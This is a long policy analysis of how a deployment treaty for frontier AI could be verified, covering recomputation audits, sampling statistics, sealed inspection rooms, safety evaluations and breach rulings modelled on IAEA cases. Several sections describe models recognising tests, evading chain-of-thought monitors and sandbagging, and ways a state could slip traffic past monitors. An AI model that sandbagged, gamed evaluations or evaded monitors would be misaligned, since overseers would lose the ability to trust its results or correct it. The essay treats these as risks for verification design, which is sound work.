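The scheme depends on getting exactly the same answer twice from the same model, which is difficult because computers round numbers at every step. Adding the numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and occasionally the next word the model produces. Cankaya showed in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) that auditors can reproduce the original rounding on different types of Nvidia chip without slowing the original run. They need a record of the hardware,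 the weights, the software, how the developer spread the model across the chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these, a single number, changes from moment to moment. However, the demonstration used a small model and software that was not built for speed.

### How many requests the inspectorate has to check

If a fraction f of the traffic breaks the rule, one randomly chosen check misses the violation with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. When 1% of the traffic breaks the rule, 300 checks all miss it about 5% of the time. The same calculation applies to chips missing from a declaration.

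If a fraction f of the traffic breaks the rule, the chance that n random checks all miss it is (1 − f)^n. When f is small, this is close to e^(−fn), which falls to 5% when fn reaches about 3. So if n random checks find nothing, the inspectorate can say with 95% confidence that less than 3/n of the traffic broke the rule.

| Random checks | Chance of catching a 1% violation | Chance of catching a 0.1% violation | Largest violation that could still escape (95% confidence) |
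|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | Almost certain | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Almost certain | Over 99.9% | 0.03% |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so auditing a very large one can take little effort. But a small percentage of its requests can still be a large deployment. Cankaya assumes that 200,000 chips might handle 17 billion requests a day, and 1% of that is 170 million.

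If State A's 20 million users each sent ten requests a day, they would account for about 1.2% of this traffic, and 300 random checks would have a 97% chance of catching them on the first day. If the developer's own engineers sent 1.7 million requests a day, or 0.01% of the total, 300 daily checks would catch them on only 3% of days. The chance of catching them at least once would rise to 70% over 40 days. With 10,000 checks a day, the inspectorate would have a 95% chance of catching the engineers within three days, while recomputing fewer than one request in a million.

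Counting requests can also mislead, because a single instruction from an engineer may keep an AI agent running for hours. Weighting the sample by computing time would be better, because long jobs would then be more likely to be selected.

These figures hold only if taps monitor every chip's traffic. If State A ran the new model only at an undeclared site, the monitored traffic would contain no violations, so no number of checks would find one. About 1% of AI computing is outside large data centres, according to the estimate in Rodriguez and Cox, and even that could serve many users.

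State A might also smuggle traffic past the taps, for instance by radio or through the power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates, from three weeks of research, that cheap enclosures, sensors and jamming could limit such leaks to a few kilobits per second in a guarded building. Five kilobits per second is roughly a hundred words of plain text every second, which is too little to serve the public but might be quite useful to a small group of officials.

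The inspectorate must also choose its checks at random, so that State A cannot predict them. Cankaya's scheme handles this fairly well, because the inspectorate chooses among fingerprints it already has. However, the inspectorate should not base the whole sample on State A's own list of traffic, because State A could label the traffic most worth checking as file transfers.

Finally, the formula assumes that a check always recognises a violation when it samples one. If checks recognise only half of the violations they sample, the chance that 300 checks all miss a 1% violation rises from 5% to 22% (0.995^300). The assumption is reasonable for a deployment date, since the model is either on the list or it isn't. It is much weaker for rules about what people may do with a model, because a person or a program has to judge what a conversation was for.

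Checks can also fail when no one has cheated. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, or the auditing software may have a bug. If one recomputation in 100,000 failed for such reasons, 10,000 checks a day would produce a false alarm every ten days on average, and State A could dismiss a real violation as one of them. Cankaya wants both sides to measure typical errors in advance and agree on how far to escalate an investigation. A critic of Cankaya's draft replied that the detector's rate of false alarms limits how reliably any procedure can attribute a mismatch, whoever runs it.

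This is a good objection, but it is less serious for dates than for many other rules. The inspectorate could take another hundred samples from the same chips and the same hour. An unapproved model in regular use would leave many bad answers among them, whereas a cosmic ray would probably leave one.

### Protecting the weights and the users

A developer would be putting its model weights, its most valuable file, in a room that contains a rival's computers. In Cankaya's scheme, the weights and conversations never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The computers in the sealed room connect to the outside only through a few one-way optical links, and State A sees every message before it leaves.

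Cankaya would tolerate some hidden leakage from the main data centre but hardly any from this room. At one kilobit per second, a thief would need about 250 years to copy a model with a trillion eight-bit weights, but under half a minute to copy a page describing a new training method. A rigged computer could also leak a single bit by returning a different result from the others, so the two sides would have to limit how many mismatches they accept before investigating.

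The AI Futures Project's plan left open how to confirm which model is answering users without reading the answers. This scheme partly solves that problem. No inspector sees the question from Nairobi, but the inspectorate's computer processes it. To enforce a date, that computer only has to match the model and reproduce the answer. If the treaty also banned certain uses, AI software would have to read and judge the conversations, which is a good reason to keep such bans out of a deployment treaty.

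State A also has to keep the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, for as long as the inspectorate may ask for it. This conflicts with companies' promises to delete customers' conversations. The treaty should limit how long the conversations are kept, perhaps to the hold period plus a few months, and should forbid State A from using them for anything else. The second rule would be difficult for outsiders to check.

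A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a rival's computers. It cryptographically proves that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data that went into it. State A could prove that an approved model produced the answer, and the inspectorate would learn nothing about the weights. The proofs are slow to produce, and Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a fairly small model. But the inspectorate needs only a sample, and 100 chips out of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If the system's measured scaling continues, a model a hundred times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs. Engineers have not yet made these proofs account for the exact rounding of real AI chips.

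Baker and colleagues worry that governments could use the monitors to collect secrets or gain power over companies, and that some security features could let whoever controls them switch chips off. They would limit monitoring to very large amounts of computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action that the hardware makes possible. If a treaty covered secret military use, the size limit would also let armies run a small number of chips unobserved.

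### Costs and progress

Cankaya thinks the monitoring equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets, and nobody has yet built the whole system. If State A's 600,000 chips cost $40,000 each, including their share of the servers, 1% would be $240 million and 10% would be $2.4 billion. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for hardware that rival states could rely on range from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility".

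Some of the parts are ordinary products. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that manufacturers already sell optical splitters in large numbers, and that the German stock exchange uses fast programmable taps to record trading traffic. Neither device was designed to resist a hostile government. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require the filter that strips hidden messages out of network traffic to be hard-wired, and nobody has yet built a hard-wired version.

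Amodo Design is building a pilot that uses network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It has also tested memory wipes, in which a machine fills its memory with data that the inspector supplies and then proves that it has done so. A successful wipe would leave no room for an undeclared model. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* puts the time for a current Nvidia system at about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow to write, or 43 minutes if the disks are left out. Few companies would accept losing a day of computing at every wipe, so removing the disks from monitored machines might be easier.

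These systems also need to be tested by people who try hard to break them. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial on 16 Nvidia H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. The institute chooses the attacks without showing Lucid the plan, and the results will be published even if the system fails. Attackers will try to fake power readings, forge the chips' reports of what they are running, and send data by hidden routes. Lucid hopes to have key components tested this way within 18 months.

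Lucid Computing also relays Amodo's assessment that the basic algorithms have advanced well, but that the security of the recomputation servers, the checks on installed taps and the physical security of sites are all behind schedule. At the time of the assessment, nobody had started attacking recomputation systems to find their weaknesses. Few people work on these problems so far. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a May meeting about producing trustworthy evidence on AI systems, counts just over 100 researchers and engineers.

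Lucid says its system is not good enough for a treaty. The system has two servers, and nobody knows how to extend the design to 100,000 chips. The company expects the hardest part to be the number of devices that someone would have to install in the path of the traffic and then check.

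## Checking that safety conditions were met

Even if inspectors can prove which file State A's chips are running and when they started, they still need to establish whether the developer met the treaty's two safety conditions: outside tests for help with biological weapons, and protection of the weights against theft. Unlike the start date, whether a model is safe enough is a matter of judgement, and competent people can disagree about the same results.

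Even if the treaty sets the test and the pass mark in advance, someone still has to decide whether the score is a good predictor of how the model will behave once deployed.

### From the developer's tests to the released model

The developer tests first, since nobody else has the model yet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers, among other things, whether prompts can bypass the model's safeguards, whether it obeys restrictions, and how well monitors can follow its reasoning. OpenAI also simulated its own staff's use of a coding agent to forecast how the model might misbehave in such work. But the developer chose the tests and wrote the report, so an inspectorate should treat the results as claims to check.

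Outside evaluators would test the model next. Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, both tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment, meaning whether it does what its developer intends. How much evaluators learn depends mostly on their access. If State A's developer offers only the finished product, they will see it refuse questions about pathogens but won't learn whether it could have answered them. The treaty should therefore guarantee evaluators a version that doesn't refuse, the text of the model's reasoning, permission to train the model further, and enough computing power for thousands of attempts. To test the theft condition, they also need access to the developer's network and the people who guard it.

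The developer then has to explain in writing why the results show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes this case in a chain of numbered claims. On misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, the company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately, which makes this much more useful than a general assurance. The report also lists changes to Anthropic's own thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may revise its own policy, but a treaty would have to give control of the thresholds to someone other than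 the developer.

Finally, inspectors have to confirm that the public gets the model that the evaluator tested. Since the fingerprint doesn't cover the filters, they could keep a secret set of 1,000 dangerous requests and send them to the service after release. If the safeguards blocked 990 of these requests during the evaluation but only 900 after release, the difference would be too large to be due to chance, and State A would have to explain it.

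### How far to trust the results

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A finding of low risk that rests on limited capabilities gives a treaty only weak reassurance, because capabilities change with each new model. An equally careful report on next year's model might not support the same conclusion.

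The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though it did neither. Even this access mattered, because examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A treaty body with only the public version would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

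METR has also looked at the risk that AI automates research and development. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If crossing a threshold brings a model under the treaty, the treaty has to specify what the secretariat should do when an evaluator finds only that a crossing is plausible. It would be safer to cover any model that the evaluator can't show to be below the threshold.

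Better tests would help, but models now score so high on some existing ones that the results no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated in this way. A pass mark written into an annex could become useless for the same reason within months.

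**Models that recognise tests.** A bigger problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, without a change of course, future versions will always know when they are being tested. That goes further than the evidence, though the trend is clearly in the wrong direction. He accepts that, for now, monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

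According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also worries that its own models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may "sandbag", or deliberately underperform. A model might do this for reasons of its own or because people instructed it to, and the second possibility matters more for a treaty. State A's developer could train the model to fail biology questions during the evaluation, then reverse the training on day 91. Evaluators have some defence if they can train the model themselves, because a little extra training often restores an ability that someone has taught a model to hide.

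Evaluation awareness also undermines the statistics. As with random audits of a data centre, 3,000 clean results would normally put the rate of dangerous behaviour below 0.1%. If 20 million users each sent ten requests a day, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 200,000 dangerous responses daily. Even the 0.1% limit assumes that the model treats test requests like real ones. If it doesn't, the results show only how it behaves in tests, however many are run.

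Real use is therefore valuable evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A treaty evaluator has to decide before release and can't have that evidence, but releasing the model in stages would supply some of it. Anthropic did this voluntarily with its Mythos-class models. In a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei says the company had them in February but offered them only to a limited set of partners until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. A limited release is much closer to real use than a test is, though it doesn't show how millions of strangers will use a model.

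### Who should run the evaluation

Unlike private evaluators, national institutes have access to secret information about weapons. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the US government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, but lacks usable arrangements for applying them to model evaluations. Khan also doubts the need for a large industry of certified private assessors, because governments use such assessors when officials have too much work, and there are only about five frontier developers. Under a treaty, though, an American institute's approval of an American model would have to convince the Chinese government.

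Evaluators could instead work inside the developer. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

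Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But developers still choose who evaluates them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with what they receive.

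Deep access did not make the evidence public either. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, but under a treaty, China would have to accept the word of an American nonprofit without seeing the evidence that an American company had redacted. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw everything were unsure what it meant.

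Rivals would trust the treaty body's own staff more, but the staff could not soon match the skill of the institutes or METR, so they probably shouldn't run most of the tests. They could choose the evaluator, send an observer, keep some test questions secret from everyone else, and repeat perhaps a tenth of the work. A few of them should also read the unredacted report. Khan recommends a similar rule for American law, under which developers would file a confidential full report so that a regulator can check whether the public version is complete.

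METR (2026) reported in June that periodic assessments of a whole company looked more promising than assessing one model at its public release. This makes sense for a treaty that also covers internal use, because engineers may be using a powerful model long before anyone plans to sell it. The treaty could require a company-wide assessment every three months and keep the narrower tests for each notified model.

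### When the evaluator misses the deadline

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it lacked the staff or hardware to finish in time, the developer could deploy "without penalty".

Khan calls this the crux of the proposal. The rule would constrain developers least when the evaluator was busiest, and they could release a model because nobody had managed to check it. A draft House bill implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks expert staff would be the main shortage, since testing a model takes much less computing than training one. OpenAI would keep developers liable for severe harm, but a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. Khan suggests replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension.

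Suppose five developers each submit three models a year and the evaluator can evaluate only twelve. If models could be released by default once the deadline passed, three a year would reach the public unevaluated. If they were held until evaluated, the queue would grow by three a year, and after four years a newly submitted model would wait a year. The choice of default also changes how people behave before the deadline.

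| If the report isn't ready on day 90 | What happens to State A's model | Who gains by causing delay |
|---|---|---|
| Release by default | Anyone may use it | The developer, by answering questions slowly |
| Continued hold | It waits until the report arrives | Rival states, by starving the evaluator of money |
| One 30-day extension | It waits until day 120, when the council must decide | Either side, but only for a month |

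American drug law uses both defaults. A company may start a clinical trial 30 days after applying unless the regulator objects, but it can't sell a new drug just because the regulator missed its target date. The same approach would suit AI quite well. If the evaluator is late, State A's developer might be allowed to add a few thousand supervised testers, but not to release the model to the public. Publishing the weights should always wait for the evaluator's decision. The review clock should also stop while the evaluator is waiting for an answer from the developer, so that the developer gains little by stalling.

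Whether the evaluator can block a deployment is a separate question. Anthropic's June framework, unlike OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail testing. Amodei says he publicly argued for this power when the position was unpopular. But Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that a bill Anthropic later drafted would set a very high bar for using that power. A treaty can partly avoid this dispute by making passing the test a condition of deployment. The model then stays on hold until it passes, and nobody has to order a block.

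### After release

Some failures appear only after release, and some go unnoticed even then. The same security blogger reports that Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had missed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The company then revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Eleven months is more than three times as long as State A's 90-day hold, so a treaty should make the developer repeat the main safeguard tests every month or so and let inspectors send their own test requests without warning.

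States would also need a duty to report incidents, and the hard part is defining an incident. Khan notes that in 2022 the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later it still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. A duty to report "dangerous model behaviour" could easily run into the same problem. A closed list of events would be easier to apply. It might include theft of the weights, an agent breaking into a computer system without permission, and a safeguard that stops working for more than a day. Failures of test environments belong on the list too, even if no customer ever used the model.

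The treaty also has to specify how quickly incidents must be reported, to whom, and who may read the reports. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. State A could pass such reports to the secretariat on the same schedule. A bilateral channel like the one planned between Washington and Beijing might be quicker, but would leave everyone else uninformed. To encourage honesty, the treaty could treat hiding an incident as a breach, but not the incident itself. Incident reporting doesn't work well for published weights, because the developer can't see what people do with them.

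### Accepting each other's results

If every party insisted on its own evaluation, State A's developer might face dozens, and each evaluator would need a copy of the model or access to it. Each evaluation would cost money and create another chance to steal the weights. Governments have reduced similar duplication elsewhere, usually by accepting only part of each other's work. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted chemical safety data from each other's laboratories if the laboratories follow common test methods and quality rules, but each government still decides for itself whether the chemical is safe. Under the Common Criteria arrangement for security products, members generally recognise each other's certificates only up to the second of seven levels of scrutiny.

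AI has no comparable methods to recognise yet. Khan observes that even the measures OpenAI wanted to build on, including American state laws, voluntary commitments and the EU's code of practice, don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. Small differences in method can also change a result greatly. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt, institutes reporting honestly will give a success rate of 5% if they allow one attempt and 64% if they allow twenty (1 − 0.95^20). A common standard therefore has to fix the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, how much extra training it gets, and what access the evaluator has.

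Publishing the test questions would help other states check the work, but it would also let developers train on them, and a good test about biological weapons contains information that nobody should publish. Two institutes could avoid publishing their questions by each testing the same older model with its own secret set. If their scores agreed within a set margin, each could accept the other's results on new models, while keeping the right to repeat a few tests chosen at random. This would fit the scientific work on comparable tests that Singapore's foreign minister proposed in September.

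Khan warns that a single international standard would give industry a single place to lobby. Some influence is unavoidable because the companies know most about how to test their models. Khan would limit it by having a public body write and publish the final methods, and someone else validate them. It seems realistic for the United States and China to start by accepting each other's raw data and leave disputes over whether a model met the safety conditions for later.

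### Building the treaty into the agents

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes instead that states deploy AI agents that refuse to break a treaty. An agent would follow its user's instructions unless they violated a designated text, which the paper calls an AI-guiding treaty. Suppose an official in State A tells an agent on day 50 to connect the new model to a ministry's computers. The agent would refuse because the earliest lawful date is day 90.

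Because State A's agents would carry out its promise by themselves, other governments would not need to watch everything the agents do. Such monitoring might reveal military or commercial secrets. The paper suggests that the agents could interpret the treaty under the ordinary law of treaties, or under special rules with an arbitration body to settle disputes. States would be responsible for their agents' actions. The proposal covers agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later, so it would not yet cover the agents that State A's developer uses.

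The main objection is that State A controls the agents. It could retrain them, or show inspectors the treaty-following version and run an ordinary one elsewhere. To rule that out, inspectors would have to establish which models State A's data centres are running, which is the problem discussed in the previous section. They would also need to be confident that an agent that follows the treaty in tests will follow it in use, and METR's reviews and the GPT-6.2 results give little reason for that confidence. Even an agent that does follow the treaty might go ahead if State A gave it a forged certificate of the evaluator's approval. Treaty-following agents therefore seem more useful for stopping a hasty official or catching a badly worded instruction than for stopping a government that has decided to deploy early.

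## From evidence to a ruling that a state has broken the treaty

Suppose inspectors report on day 52 that State A's public AI service answers questions very much like the model State A notified on day 0. State A says the public is still using the old model. The inspectors have found an anomaly, which becomes a breach only when a body with the authority to rule on it says so. In existing treaties that body is nearly always a council of governments.

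The Chemical Weapons Convention is vague about who makes the final decision on whether a state has broken it, as Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Some negotiators thought each state should judge for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to decide. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the council has the power to decide.

### Who decides, and by what majority

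| Step | Chemical weapons | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for an explanation | Any party, through the council | The agency's staff |
| Getting further access | Any party, unless three quarters of the council object | The director general asks, and the Board can call access essential and urgent |
| Reporting the facts | The inspection team | The inspectors, through the director general |
| Ruling on a breach | The council, by two thirds of all its members | The Board, by a majority of those voting yes or no |
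| Referring the case | The council or the full conference may go to the UN | The Board must report to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly |
| Disputes about what the text means | The International Court of Justice, if both sides agree | The same court, unless the parties choose another method |

The size of the majority required can decide whether a motion passes. The IAEA's Board has 35 members, and on 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The motion would have failed under the chemical weapons rule, which would have required 24 votes. Abstentions don't affect the result under the IAEA's rule, but they have the same effect as votes against under the chemical weapons rule. An AI treaty should probably count only the votes cast, since many governments will not want to offend the United States or China by voting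 yes. It should also bar the accused state from voting.

A treaty between two rivals may have no procedure for ruling that one of them has broken it. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that the American-Russian commission for the New START nuclear treaty decides by consensus, so either country could block a ruling against it. In January 2023 the US State Department declared on its own that Russia was not complying, and Russia suspended its participation the next month. Under a similar agreement, the United States and China could accuse each other of violations but would get no ruling on whether the accusations were true.

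### How sure the council has to be

Neither the Chemical Weapons Convention nor the IAEA's statute sets a standard of proof, and international bodies have chosen very different ones. The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges, such as genocide. The chemical weapons organisation's team for identifying attackers in Syria requires only reasonable grounds. Even so, the team did not attribute attacks from March 2017 to the Syrian air force until April 2020.

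The right standard of proof depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the probability that State A broke the rule, W the harm of a wrongful finding and M the harm of missing a breach. Ruling against State A does less expected harm than clearing it when p is greater than W/(W + M). If a wrongful finding is nine times as bad as a missed breach, the council should be at least 90% sure. But a two-week pause does much less damage than a formal finding. If wrongly ordering a pause is a third as bad as wrongly leaving a dangerous model in use, 25% is enough. So a treaty should have at least two standards, a low one for temporary measures and a high one for the ruling.

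MIRI's draft treaty partly avoids the problem of proving intent. If a state does unauthorised AI work above the draft's limits, the agency presumes that the aim was superintelligence. A deployment treaty could similarly leave out motive. Inspectors would have to show that the notified file was serving the public before day 90, but they would not have to show why.

### Separating the state from the company

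The ruling also has to identify what State A itself did wrong. If a ministry ordered the release, or controlled the people who carried it out, international law treats the release as the state's own act. If the developer acted alone, State A is responsible only for failing to stop the developer.

The Tehran hostage case shows both kinds of responsibility. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held that the militants who stormed the US embassy were not at first acting for Iran, but that Iran had still broken its duty to protect the embassy. When Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going, the occupation became Iran's own act. State A's position could change in the same way if its government learned of the release on day 51 and then defended it.

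The duty to control private actors is usually one of due diligence, meaning that a state must make a serious effort but need not guarantee a result. In a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, an international tribunal said that a state sponsoring a mining company must have suitable laws and enforce them, and that riskier activities demand more care. For State A, the council would ask whether early deployment was illegal under national law, whether a regulator was watching for it, and how quickly the regulator acted. A government that knew about the deployment on day 51 would have a good defence if it shut the service down that day, but hardly any if it waited until day 80.

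MIRI's draft is stricter because it requires parties to "prohibit and prevent" forbidden work by anyone in their jurisdiction. This rule is simpler to apply, but a careful government would be in breach if a company deceived it, which might discourage that government from reporting the company. A reasonable middle course is to presume that State A failed in its duty and let it prove otherwise, because it holds most of the evidence. The Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, offers some precedent. The International Court of Justice did not formally reverse the burden of proof, but it let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines.

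### Iran's two cases

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran. IAEA inspectors investigated, and in November 2003 the director general reported that Iran had hidden enrichment and other nuclear work for many years. The United States wanted the Board to declare non-compliance at once. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and preferred to keep talking, so the Board deplored the breaches without calling them non-compliance.

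Iran resumed part of the work in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found it in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards, September 24, 2005* (2005). The text of the resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), lists seven earlier resolutions on the case and refers to the November 2003 report for the list of breaches. The Board therefore had the essential facts for 22 months before its finding, and spent that time on diplomacy.

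Even then, the IAEA's board set no date for reporting Iran to the Security Council, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* noted at the time. The board voted to report Iran on 4 February 2006, by 27 votes to 3. UN sanctions followed that December, lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal and returned in 2025.

The second case began in 2019, when inspectors found uranium particles at a site Iran had never declared. In January 2020 Iran refused them access to two more places. The Board called for access on 19 June 2020, and Iran let the inspectors in that August and September. But Iran's explanations did not satisfy them, and the Board passed four more resolutions by the end of 2024.

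On 31 May 2025 the IAEA's director general concluded in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025) that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites. The agency's Board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June. The vote was 19 to 3, with China, Russia and Burkina Faso against and 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States soon joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency.

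The statute says the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement for the four governments behind the resolutions, says the Board held off reporting Iran at five meetings in a row to give it time to change course. In the meantime, the Board's requests for information sometimes made things worse. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that a November resolution led Iran to cancel an agreed process for resuming inspections.

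| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Board's first formal step | 19 June 2003 | 19 June 2020 |
| Technical report behind the finding | November 2003 | 31 May 2025 |
| Finding of non-compliance | 24 September 2005 | 12 June 2025 |
| Vote to report to the Security Council | 4 February 2006 | 9 September 2026 |
| From first step to finding | 27 months | Almost 5 years |
| From finding to that vote | 133 days | 454 days |

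The September 2026 vote has not changed much so far. Russia and China can veto any penalty, and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). At a Security Council meeting in October, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, asked for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By mid-November inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Nobody outside Iran can say what has happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

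Iran was an unusually hard case, with a war in the middle of it. But the board made its finding 12 days after the 2025 report, which shows that a board can move quickly once its members want to act. Most of the delay came from governments deciding whether to act.

### When a state refuses access

In June 2025, the IAEA's Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate fully with the investigation "constitutes non-compliance" (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). It did not find that Iran had diverted nuclear material to weapons. In a separate paragraph, it found that the agency was "not able to verify" that there had been no diversion. Iran's safeguards agreement lets the Board make the second finding without proof of diversion.

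A refusal can therefore be a breach in its own right, provided the treaty makes access a duty. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it one, since each party "shall permit" a challenge inspection. An AI treaty should copy this and give the council three possible findings: that State A deployed early, that it refused access, or that nobody could verify whether it had deployed early. The council should not treat a refusal as proof of early deployment, because State A might be hiding a military network that has nothing to do with the model. But the consequences of refusing should be at least as serious as those of deploying early, or guilty governments would refuse access.

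A state may give a reason for refusing inspectors. Iran's ambassador said that military strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. The four Western powers reply that no technical reason now keeps inspectors out, according to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*. Such a dispute is hard to settle from outside. A treaty could at least require State A to say which rooms are unsafe and until when, and to hand over other evidence in the meantime, such as the stored traffic records.

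### State A's forty days

If State A admitted the release, the council could vote within days. A denial could delay the ruling until after the violation had ended. Suppose a rival complains on day 52 and the treaty uses the chemical weapons deadlines. State A replies on day 63, and the rival requests a challenge inspection the next day. Inspectors enter by about day 70 and may stay for 84 hours. Their final report is due within 30 days of finishing, by about day 104. The early deployment would have ended on day 90, when the release became lawful (assuming State A had met the safety conditions by then).

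Skipping the question would not help enough. An inspection requested on day 52 could still produce its final report as late as day 92.

| | Chemical weapons deadlines | Same, without the question | A faster procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Day 52 | Day 52 | Day 52 |
| State A's reply | Day 63 | None | Day 54 |
| Temporary order to stop | None | None | Day 55 |
| Inspectors inside | Day 70 | Day 58 | Day 56 |
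| Inspection ends | Day 74 | Day 62 | Day 60 |
| Final report | Day 104 | Day 92 | Day 67 |
| Ruling | After day 104 | After day 92 | Day 74 |

The faster procedure takes its 48-hour deadline for a reply from the test-ban treaty and its 24-hour deadline for access from MIRI's draft. The inspectors have a week to write their report, and the council has a week to consider it. If State A obeyed the temporary order, the public would have the model for five days instead of 40.

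The drafters could also fix this with a simple clause stating that days of unlawful use do not count towards the hold period. State A would then still have to complete 40 days of the hold after withdrawing the model, and could not end its breach just by waiting for day 90.

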